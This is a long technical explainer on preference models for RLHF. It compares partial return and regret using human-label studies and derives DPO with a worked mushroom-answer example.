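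People may be able to recognise good decisions without knowing how to calculate regret. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people learned to calculate either regret or partial return in one grid world and then compared segments in another, with ten people in each group. The training shifted answers towards partial return but not towards regret, and those trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. The untrained group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. The experimenters suggest that future training should encourage people to judge regret intuitively.

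### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The correction for luck assumes that people prefer a good decision that ends badly to a bad decision that ends well. Under this assumption, a judge who sees the winning lottery ticket still prefers the segment in which the agent didn't buy one. If the judge gave luck even one hundredth of its full weight, this preference would reverse, because the winning ticket would score −0.9 + 0.01 × 99.9 ≈ 0.1, slightly better than not buying.

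Psychologists have found that outcomes affect how people rate decisions, a tendency known as outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students rated medical decisions and monetary gambles higher when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 692 people. The participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3.

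| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect persisted, at 0.64 standard deviations, among people who said that outcomes should not count, but they were a minority. On average, each group rated the importance of considering the outcome above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, so many people who judge by outcomes may do so on principle. The experiment used written cases and ratings of single decisions, so it would be risky to infer from it how strongly outcomes affect comparisons of video clips. Outcomes also didn't completely determine the ratings, since the average was still positive after a failure.

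Preferences based on outcomes can mislead a learner that treats them as judgments of decisions. Suppose a bet wins 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 200 in the other. Its expected return is −1.01, so the agent should decline it. Judges who look only at the outcome prefer a winning bet to no bet 73% of the time and almost never prefer a losing one, so overall they prefer the bet 72% of the time. The learner gives the bet the same advantage whether it won or lost, so it will fit an advantage of log(0.72 / 0.28), or about +1, and take the bet whenever it can.

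Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge segments by decisions or by outcomes, depending partly on their training and the wording of the question. Where people judge by outcomes, Knox and colleagues suggest dropping the luck correction from the formula, which would still count the start and end of a segment. That would describe the judges better, but the theorem would no longer hold, because the uncorrected formula ranks a win above a safe choice and a safe choice above a loss, whatever the prize.

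*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes deliberately collecting both partial-return and regret judgments. In a lottery, partial-return judgments show that winning is better than losing, and regret judgments show that buying a ticket is a mistake, so a learner gets more information from both than from either alone.

### Noisy choices

The training loss also assumes that people choose noisily according to the logistic rule, which is often called Boltzmann rationality. The identifiability theorem doesn't need this assumption.

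The rule describes a judge who knows the regrets exactly but chooses somewhat at random. Real judges also make mistakes about the regrets. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related point that an agent whose actions reveal its preferences would have to estimate the value of its actions perfectly to be perfectly Boltzmann-rational. The paper studies agents that are still learning, as many annotators are.

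The standard formula also treats judges as equally reliable everywhere. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the rationality parameter β, which multiplies the gap between two options, is usually fixed at a single value, and warns that the learned reward can then fit the effects of human bias. Suppose that judges are alert to crashes, with β = 1, but less alert to wasted steps, with β = 0.5. A gap of 2 due to wasted steps then produces a 73% majority instead of 88%. A learner that assumes β = 1 will estimate that gap as 1, and will accept too many wasted steps to avoid a crash.

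Some preferences don't fit any order. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical example with four possible answers, in which 64% of judges prefer c to b, 98% prefer b to d, and 94% prefer d to c. No set of scores, whether rewards or advantages, can produce this cycle, and the majority condition in the theorem also fails. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often people have such preferences.

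### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Most algorithms assume that people judge segments by partial return. Knox and colleagues examined in 2023 what these algorithms learn if people judge by advantage instead. The training loss uses a score for each step but doesn't specify whether that score is a reward or an advantage. If the labels come from judges who add up optimal advantages, the best-fitting score is the optimal advantage. The algorithm then treats this score as a reward and runs reinforcement learning on it.

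This sounds like a serious mistake, since the advantage already includes the future and the algorithm adds up the future again. But if the advantage is exact, the optimal policies don't change. In every state the best action has an optimal advantage of zero, and all other actions have less. When the algorithm treats these numbers as rewards:

- no reward is positive, so no policy can have a total above zero;
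- every state offers an action with a reward of zero, so the agent can always achieve a total of zero;
- the value of every state is therefore zero, and the value of an action is just its own reward.

When the optimal advantage is used as the reward, the best action is the one with the highest reward, and that action was also optimal in the original task. In the corridor, the rewards become 0 for a step forward, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step back. An agent that walks straight out collects 0. An agent that stands still three times on average collects −3 on average, which is the difference between its original expected return of −6 and the optimal −3.

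The result holds for any discount factor, because the future is always worth zero when optimal advantages are the rewards. In the choice between 5 now and 10 two steps later, a judge with γ = 0.9 gives taking the 5 an advantage of −3.1 and waiting an advantage of 0. An algorithm that uses these advantages as rewards will wait even if its own discount factor is 0.

Knox and colleagues use this to explain why standard language model training works even though it treats each answer in a conversation as a separate problem. If the score is an advantage, choosing the highest-scoring answer is correct, and the code is the same in both cases. The explanation requires annotators to take into account later turns that they don't see. They would have to prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because the rest of the conversation would go better.

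### A heavily shaped reward

Reward shaping adds rewards that guide an agent towards good behaviour before it reaches the task's own reward. Careless shaping can change the optimal policy. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues analysed a form that leaves it unchanged, in which the extra reward for a step is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. These extra rewards largely cancel along a path, much as the state values cancel in the regret formula. Ng and colleagues recommended V* as an especially good choice of Φ.

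With V* as the shaping potential and no discounting, the average shaped reward for a step is r + V*(s′) − V*(s), which is the optimal advantage. An algorithm that wrongly treats the advantage as a reward therefore gives its agent the most helpful kind of shaping. The agent learns immediately whether a step was a mistake, rather than when it reaches the exit.

Knox and colleagues tested the benefit of using the advantage as the reward on 100 grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. It learned fastest with the exact advantage, second fastest with an advantage estimated from 100,000 noiseless comparisons, and slowest with the true reward.

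However, reinforcement learning is unnecessary here. An agent can choose the action with the highest advantage in each state. Knox and colleagues call this the greedy approach and consider it simpler and more appropriate. The agent doesn't need to explore the environment, which takes time and involves bad behaviour.

A true reward function is still useful when the environment changes. If the corridor's exit moves to the other end, a reward of −1 per step leads an agent to the new exit after more training. An advantage function learned before the move still gives 0 for a step towards the old exit and −2 for a step away from it, so the agent keeps going the wrong way. Knox and colleagues mention this kind of generalisation as one reason to learn a reward function for language models, and propose learning it from the regret model.

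### A bias about ending the episode

An estimated advantage won't have a maximum of exactly zero in every state, and the labels don't determine its overall level, just as they don't for a reward. The level doesn't affect the greedy approach, which only compares actions in the same state. But an algorithm that uses the estimate as a reward adds it up over time, so adding a constant to every step can determine whether the agent ever finishes.

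| Constant added to every step | Step forward | Stand still | Step back | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Leaves |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Leaves |
| +1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Stays forever |

With a constant of 1.5, standing still earns 0.5 per step forever, which is more than the agent can earn by leaving. Knox and colleagues generalise this to loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, an agent that finds a loop with a positive total reward can repeat it for an unlimited return, so it will never end the episode. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent will always end the episode, because its return would fall without limit if it went on forever.

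In the corridor, an error of up to 1 is tolerable, because standing still has an advantage of −1. But in a task where the agent should go on forever, the best loop has a total advantage of exactly zero, so even a slightly negative error is enough to make the agent leave.

Knox and colleagues therefore predicted which approach would do better when the two performed differently. If the task should end and the best loop has a positive total, the greedy approach should do better, because an agent that treats the estimate as a reward never finishes. If the task should end and the best loop has a negative total, treating the estimate as a reward should do better, because it gives the agent a reason to leave the loop, whereas errors can make a greedy agent step back and forth between two cells. For tasks that should go on forever, the predictions are reversed.

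The test used 90 small grid worlds, none larger than five cells by two. In 60 of them the agent should end the episode, and in the other 30 it should go on forever. The regret model generated the labels. Each grid world was run with every combination of 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two steps, and labels with or without noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the difference was in the predicted direction. In the other two, both approaches were near-optimal and the difference was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

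The match is close, but the prediction came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grid worlds, so the test may not be fully independent of the observations behind it. The approaches also performed the same in 93% of runs, which supports the finding that the mistake often does little harm. But grids this small give an agent few ways to go wrong, and the labels followed the regret model exactly.

### The absorbing-state remedy

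Segments that continue into the absorbing state, where the reward is always zero, fix the level of the estimate, as they do with partial return. Suppose one segment takes the last step out of the corridor and spends two steps in the absorbing state, while another takes three steps forward inside the corridor. Both have zero regret, so judges pick each half the time. If the learner assigns the value c to each step forward, the segments total c and 3c, which are equal only if c is zero.

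Knox and colleagues tried this on 30 grid worlds with three-step segments. Without the absorbing steps, the algorithm that used the estimate as a reward performed poorly. In a summary of the work, they say its performance "can be catastrophically poor." Including the absorbing steps brought the maximum in each state closer to zero, though not exactly to zero, especially with more data. It also made the algorithm about as good as the greedy approach.

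Subtracting the maximum in each state would do that. In 90 small grid worlds, this adjustment removed every difference between the two approaches. Knox and colleagues advise against it in practice because it is safe only if judges follow the regret model. If the labels came from partial return, the learned score would be a reward, and subtracting a different amount in each state could change the optimal policy. Absorbing steps are useful under either assumption.

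Knox and colleagues warn against assuming that the partial-return model is safe. Even with absorbing steps, they write, an "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced." The bias lowers performance only when it conflicts with what the task requires, so a designer could miss it in testing. They had also not worked out what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given case, so they could not tell designers how to predict the bias from the data.

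## Which measure human comparisons follow

Partial return and optimal-advantage regret often rank segments differently, so human labels can test which one better describes human judgment. In 2022, Knox and colleagues collected such labels for a task whose true reward they had written themselves, which let them calculate both measures for every segment.

### The delivery task

A van drives around a ten-by-ten grid, moving one cell at a time. Nothing in the task is random. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Every other move loses 1 point on white road and 2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, so a van that keeps driving over coins on white road gets a net reward of 0.

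Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, learned these rules by driving the van themselves. Their instructions gave the rewards as dollar amounts and the goal as the best financial result. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments, mostly three moves long. Knox and colleagues wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to work out from most cells. The regret model's assumption that judges recognise optimal behaviour would therefore sometimes fail. They also chose many pairs that the two measures rank differently.

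Of the 143 workers, 58 failed a quiz on the rules. Another 35 at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Knox and colleagues discarded the answers of both groups, which left 50 workers and 1,812 comparisons. Excluding the second group doesn't obviously favor either model, since both treat hitting a sheep as very bad. The quiz may have slightly favored regret, because two of its seven questions ask whether it is ever a good choice to hit a roadblock or enter the brick area, and the correct answer to both is yes, in certain circumstances. People who know this already accept an immediate loss for a better position later.

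### How well each model fits the labels

Knox and colleagues tested each model with 10-fold cross-validation, fitting it to nine tenths of the comparisons and measuring its loss on the remaining tenth. For partial return and regret they fitted only the scale of the rewards, which sets how noisy the model assumes the judges to be. The last column of the table shows each loss converted into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the judges' actual answers.

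| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts human comparisons better than partial return does, but neither predicts individual answers well, partly because many of the chosen pairs were close or contentious. Allowing for a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to any of the losses.

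The model in the last row gives separate weights to the value of the segment's start state, its partial return and the value of its end state. If the judges followed partial return, the weights on the two state values would be zero. If they followed regret, all three weights would be the same size, with a minus sign on the start value. The fitted weights were −0.18, 0.34 and 0.32. The judges gave the end value almost as much weight as the partial return, but gave the start value only about half the weight that regret requires.

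This shortfall can change which agent judges are predicted to prefer. Suppose that the same weights applied in the corridor. One agent starts ten moves from the exit and takes two steps forward, while another starts three moves away and takes two steps back. The fitted weights predict that 57% of judges will prefer the agent that moved forward, compared with 80% if the start value counted in full. If the first agent started thirteen moves away, the fitted weights would predict that most judges prefer the agent that stepped back.

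Another test supports the same conclusion without assuming the logistic rule. Knox and colleagues grouped pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, either 1 or 2. Within each group, judges still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return can't explain this, because the difference in partial return was the same for every pair in the group.

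### Policies learned from the labels

To test whether the better fit led to better behaviour, Knox and colleagues split the comparisons into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set under each model, and calculated the best policy for that reward. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's usually scored slightly higher.

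The regret model was already near-optimal with the first 1,437 comparisons that Knox and colleagues gathered. They collected the rest only to improve the partial-return model, which fails badly on this task without segments that end early.

They also tested the learned rewards on 100 new grids with the same rules. The regret and partial return models performed about equally well with the smallest training sets and with most of the large ones. Regret did better with training sets of intermediate size, and at two of the sizes partial return failed to reach near-optimal behaviour about twice as often.

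Knox and colleagues designed the task, and it suits their method. The true reward is a weighted sum of six features, and the learner knew both the features and the map, so it only had to learn the six weights. The judges knew how much reward everything in the grid was worth. People who compare two robot clips or two conversations don't have such values, so this study doesn't show how they weigh what they see.

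The task also has no randomness, so the labels can't distinguish regret from the change in expected return, which leaves luck in.

### Changing what people compare

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, from a team that includes Knox, asked whether people can be steered towards a measure. Most of its experiments used the same delivery task, and each compared a steered group with a control group. The experimenters tried three methods:

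- They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number.
- They taught people to calculate one of the measures, with practice and feedback, and then asked for comparisons on the same grid or in a new task with a spaceship.
- They changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

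The table shows the share of answers that match those of a faultless judge using the target measure, first for the control group and then for the steered group.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach, same grid | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
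| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four methods moved people towards partial return by ten points or more, but only the first two moved them towards regret. The experimenters report all six gains as statistically significant. However, their tests treat the comparisons as independent, although ten people supplied about 500 of them. In the teaching experiment on the same grid, the experimenters also filtered the groups unequally, removing 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learned regret.

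Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did in all four control groups, but this is weaker evidence for the 2022 result than four full replications would be. The first group is probably the 2022 dataset again, because it used the same procedure and also had 50 people over two stages, with 1,793 comparisons. In the other three, both segments in a pair began in the same state, so the start value cancelled out. Those groups support counting the end of a segment, but they don't test the start value, the part of regret that fitted worst in 2022.

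A further experiment added tunnels that carry the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good decision when the van is far from its destination and a bad one when it is close. In this setting, regret and the change in expected return can rank paths differently. In a control group of ten people, the change in expected return matched 67.8% of the answers and regret matched 65.9%, which is too close to choose between them. The match with regret fell to 61.2% when people were asked which path reflects better decision-making. The match with the change in expected return rose to 69.4% when they were asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a question the experimenters meant to favour that measure. Neither change was statistically significant. Measured by cross-entropy loss, however, the second question shifted answers significantly towards regret.

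### If the measure can be taught

These experiments show that a designer partly chooses the preference model. A dataset's labels depend on the instructions as well as the judges, so a method that does well on one dataset may do badly on another whose judges were asked a different question. A designer can also try to collect the kind of labels an algorithm is designed for, and rewording the question costs almost nothing.

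Labels that fit the assumed model are not always more useful, though. People who had learned to compare partial returns gave answers that fit the partial-return model well, but the reward functions learned from those answers under that model were often poor. The experimenters attribute this at least partly to a shortage of segments that end early, which left the comparisons without some of the information needed to learn a good reward function.

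Participants also rated how much they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). On the delivery grid, the average rating was 4.2 among those who learned partial return and 6.3 among those who learned regret. In the spaceship experiment, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. When people apply a rule they partly disagree with, their comparisons reflect the rule, but the learning algorithm will treat them as the people's own preferences.

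Teaching regret is also difficult in practice. The program could display regret and mark practice answers right or wrong because the experimenters had the true reward. People usually collect comparisons because nobody can write down the reward, and in that case the program can't display regret or mark answers for the task itself. The alternative is to teach the idea in a task with a known reward and hope that it carries over, but this didn't raise the match with regret in the spaceship experiment.

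Designers may not be sure which measure their judges use. In 2022, Knox and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong one by generating labels with each model and learning from them with the other. Learning with partial return from regret labels worked better than learning with regret from partial-return labels. The regret model therefore seems to improve results more when it matches the judges and harm them more when it doesn't.

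### Feedback that depends on the learner

Both models assume that a segment is worth the same whoever produced it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested a similar assumption by having people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green cells, "alright" dogs went around them by a longer route than necessary, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route.

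Each participant watched the dog for three episodes and rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog behaved in one of the three ways for the first two episodes and in the alright way for the third. The first step of the third episode was identical for everyone, so any difference in its rating had to come from what the dog had done before.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
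|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage under the learner's current policy, A^π, rather than a fixed property of the action. This fits the bad dog better than the alright dog. The alright dog repeated its usual behaviour, so its advantage was about zero and its step should have received a neutral rating, but people punished it. Optimal advantage predicts that punishment, since the step was not on the best route, but it also predicts punishment for the bad dog, which people rewarded.

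This result fits poorly with behaviour-policy regret, even though that measure also depends on the policy. In the corridor, a step forward has a higher A^π for the dawdler than for an agent that always walks straight out, so advantage predicts a better rating. The step also has a higher behaviour-policy regret for the dawdler, which predicts a worse rating. The dog study supports the advantage prediction.

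But the participants were rating single steps to train a dog, and praise for a mediocre step can encourage a poor learner. Someone who compares two recordings may not be trying to teach anyone. The distinction isn't firm, since *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites work by Lauren Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system. The disagreement also disappears when two one-step segments start in the same state and come from the same policy, because the baseline V^π cancels and A^π and behaviour-policy regret predict the same preference.

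### The psychology of counterfactual thinking

Kim and colleagues cite psychological research to defend behaviour-policy regret. Tversky and others studied how people mentally simulate the future, while Kahneman and Miller, and separately Byrne, studied how people compare what happened with what might have happened. Kim and colleagues infer that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else could have been done.

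If that is right, it counts against partial return, which ignores both the future and the alternatives, but it doesn't show which measure should replace it. A judge might imagine the best possible continuation, which leads to optimal advantage, or the continuation that this particular agent would produce, which leads to behaviour-policy regret or to the model that Assmus and colleagues propose. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the judge's preference between two partial solutions reverses depending on whether the imagined ending is favourable.

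Both kinds of regret compare an action with the best one available, but a judge may instead compare it with the usual action or with what the judge would have done. The dog's trainers seem to have judged it against its own past behaviour.

Kim and colleagues also argue that people often prefer a decision that would have turned out well in most circumstances to one that happened to get a higher reward. They support this with a diagram and a citation rather than new data, and experiments on outcome bias show that people tend to judge decisions by their results. None of this research establishes that people add up a shortfall over the steps of a segment, which all the models here require.

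Some psychology suggests that human comparisons don't follow total regret. According to the peak-end rule, which *PREFAB* (2026) uses to decide which moments of an experience people should annotate, people remember an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one segment has optimal advantages of 0, −4 and −4, and another has −4, −4 and −1. The totals are −8 and −9, so the regret model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the first. A judge who averages the worst and last steps gives the segments −4 and −2.5, and prefers the second.

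The peak-end rule comes from people's ratings of their own experiences, so it may not apply to someone watching a robot. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) offers two hypotheses about how people judge a robot's behaviour before they step in to correct it. The first is that the behaviour looks steadily worse to them until they intervene. The second, inspired by the rule, is that it looks better up to some peak and then worse. The two hypotheses produce different preferences between earlier and later moments of the same recording.

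### Robots and dialogue

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how well partial return and the two kinds of regret fit human labels from robot control or dialogue. Researchers collect such labels, but they use them to train and compare algorithms. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of videos for each of two simulated robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. An algorithm can outperform others on those labels for many reasons besides a correct assumption about the judges.

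For *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), one person labelled 1,000 pairs of simulated drone flights. The same person had designed the reward for the manoeuvre by hand, yet disagreed with it in some of the comparisons. The paper attributes the disagreement to the limits of hand-made rewards. Another possibility is that the designer was judging something other than the total reward within each clip. The labels alone can't show which explanation is right.

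In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared simulated robot segments, each shown with its total reward (partial return). In one example, most of them preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The paper describes the displayed number as a tiebreaker for unclear cases. But displaying partial return raised agreement with it from 48.6% to 75.3% in the delivery task, so it probably also made the volunteers favour higher-return segments in their other answers.

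Other work now assumes the 2022 finding. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses it to decide how its simulated judges answer, so its results can't count as further evidence for the finding.

Dialogue is harder to test because most language-model datasets compare single answers, which can't distinguish the measures. A test would need people to compare stretches of several turns. It would also need a way to calculate how well each conversation could still have gone. Knox and colleagues could calculate this for a van on a grid of a hundred cells, but nobody has a way to do it for a conversation.

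## Direct Preference Optimization and the one-step case

In the single-answer comparisons that DPO learns from, the state is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the task ends when the response ends. The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y given x.

### From the objective to the loss

DPO starts from the same objective as ordinary RLHF. For one prompt, the policy should maximise

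(average of r(x,y) under π) − α KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The identity from the first section gives the best policy. Nothing happens after the response, so Q*(x,y) is just the reward r(x,y):

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y) / α ) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y) / α ) over every possible response, and α log Z(x) is the value V*(x). This sum has too many terms to compute for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

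Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = α log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + α log Z(x)

The logistic rule needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so α log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = logistic( α log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − α log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π*. The loss for a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is then

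loss = −log logistic( α log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − α log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Computing the DPO loss for a pair of responses requires the log-probability of each response under both the policy being trained and the reference policy. The reference policy doesn't change, so its two log-probabilities stay fixed throughout training.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose a user asks about a mildly poisonous mushroom and the model replies with two tokens, first "not" or "very" and then "safe" or "poisonous". The best reply is "not safe", while "very poisonous" exaggerates and the other two are wrong. The reference policy picks each token with probability one half, and α = 1. Then Z(x) = 3.03 and V*(x) = log 3.03 = 1.11.

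| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* | log( π* / π_ref ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not safe | 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Very poisonous | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Not poisonous | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −1.11 |
| Very safe | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −1.11 |

Adding 1.11 to the last column gives back the rewards.

In one comparison, the judge prefers "not safe" to "very safe". At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.40 and 0.20, the gap between the log-ratios is 0.69, the predicted preference is 67% and the loss falls to 0.41. At the optimal policy the gap is 2, the prediction is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

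If every judge chose "not safe", the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. The gap settles at 2 only if 12% of judges choose "very safe", as the logistic rule predicts. Each comparison pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. At a gap of 2, the 88% of comparisons that favor "not safe" each push with strength 0.12, and the 12% that favor "very safe" each push with strength 0.88, so the pushes cancel. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

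DPO changes probabilities relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy had been four times as likely to write "very safe" as "not safe", the optimal policy would favour "not safe" by only 1.8 to 1 with the same rewards. A preferred response can also become less likely. "Very poisonous" is preferred to both wrong answers, yet its probability falls from 0.25 to 0.22. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers first, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that the log-probabilities of those answers must then fall on average during DPO.

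### Why the three measures agree

In the one-step case, the three measures give these scores:

- Partial return is r(x,y).
- Optimal advantage is Q*(x,y) − V*(x), which is r(x,y) − V*(x) because nothing follows the response.
- Behaviour-policy regret with its sign flipped is Q^μ(x,y) − V*(x). This is also r(x,y) − V*(x), because the behaviour policy μ never gets another move.

The term V*(x) is the same for two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the mushroom example, partial return scores "not safe" and "very safe" at 2 and 0, and the other two measures score them at 0.89 and −1.11. The gap is 2 in every case, so all three preference models predict that 88% of judges will prefer "not safe". The term cancels even if two different language models wrote the responses.

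DPO's success on single answers is therefore not evidence for one measure over another. Rafailov and colleagues describe the log-ratio as an implicit reward, but it is also the optimal advantage. They prove that a log-ratio can represent any reward consistent with the logistic rule by subtracting α log Z(x) from the reward. This term equals V*(x), so subtracting it turns the reward into an advantage.

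### Scoring one token at a time

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the response could also count as a sequence of actions. Knox and colleagues treat the whole response as one action because the user sees it only when it is complete. They call token-by-token selection an artificial restriction that makes the choice manageable. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues instead rederived DPO with each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and each action adds a token to it, so the model's choices are the only source of randomness.

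For a single token, the identity gives

α log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where s′ is the state with the new token added. Summed over a response, the values in the middle cancel, as they do in the regret formula. The value of the finished response is zero, which leaves

sum of rewards = V*(x) + sum of α log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

Two responses to the same prompt share V*(x), so it cancels, as α log Z(x) did before. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole response. The token-level loss is therefore exactly the DPO loss.

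In the mushroom example, the best achievable value is 1.43 after "not" and 0.62 after "very". The two tokens of "not safe" have advantages of 0.33 and 0.57, which total 0.89 when added before rounding. The tokens of "very safe" have advantages of −0.49 and −0.62, which total −1.11. The totals still differ by 2, so partial return and optimal advantage give the same difference between complete responses.

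Behaviour-policy regret agrees only when the whole response counts as one action, or when the policies that wrote the responses were already optimal. Otherwise, its token-by-token sum also depends on what the behaviour policy was likely to write after each token. Suppose the model that wrote "not safe" follows "not" with "poisonous" 90% of the time, and wrote the correct answer by chance. The model that wrote "very safe" follows "very" with "poisonous" just as often, and wrote the wrong answer by chance. Summed over both tokens, behaviour-policy regret gives a gap of 0.49, so it predicts that only 62% of judges will prefer "not safe", even though the judges saw the same two complete replies as before. Anyone using this measure must therefore decide how much text counts as one action.

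The token-level view also suggests that DPO can identify which words caused a preference. In a summary of a post about a job interview, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The token scores from a trained DPO model singled out both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. They present this as a qualitative illustration, so it doesn't show how reliably DPO identifies such words. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that the token-level optimum is hard to reach in practice because each label covers a whole response. *TGDPO* (2025) therefore adds explicit token-level rewards to the DPO objective.

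### Where the agreement ends

Partial return and optimal advantage coincide when the segments being compared start from the same state, have deterministic transitions and run to the end of the episode. Among kinds of language-model data, only complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions.

Truncated responses are the simplest exception. When the reward arrives only with the last token, as in the setup of *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), all unfinished responses have the same partial return, like segments from the middle of a chess game. Suppose judges see only the first token, "not" or "very", of the mushroom replies from the two models above. Partial return predicts that 50% of judges will prefer "not". Optimal advantage predicts 69%, because the best reply starts with "not". Behaviour-policy regret predicts 33%, because the model that wrote "not" would probably have continued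 with "poisonous".

For truncated responses, partial return also depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose "not" earned 1 immediately and whatever followed it earned 1 less. The totals for complete replies and the advantage of every token would stay the same. But the partial return of "not" would rise from 0 to 1, so the model would predict that 73% of judges prefer it to "very".

Partial return can disagree with the other two measures when the answers respond to different prompts. Suppose a judge compares "not safe" with an answer to another, easier prompt, where V* is 5 and the answer earns 4. Partial return predicts that 88% of judges will prefer the second answer because its reward is higher. Optimal advantage and behaviour-policy regret both predict that 87% will prefer "not safe", because it answers its own prompt better than the second answer does its prompt. The two prompts have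 different normalisers, so applying the DPO loss to such a pair assumes that the judge compared the quality of the answers and ignored how easy the prompts were.

Step-by-step labels for mathematical reasoning are another exception. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, describe a common way to produce them. A model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. Xiong, Shi and colleagues point out that this score is an action value. Kim and colleagues object that researchers often treat it as a local reward, although it depends on how the model continues.

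An algorithm that adds up such scores counts the same future success at every step. A solution with four steps scored at 0.75 each totals 3.0, while one with two steps scored at 0.9 each totals 1.8. The logistic rule predicts that 77% of judges will prefer the longer solution, although each of its steps is less likely to lead to the right answer. One alternative Xiong and colleagues list is to score the whole solution by its weakest step, which ranks the shorter one higher.

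### Conversations with random replies

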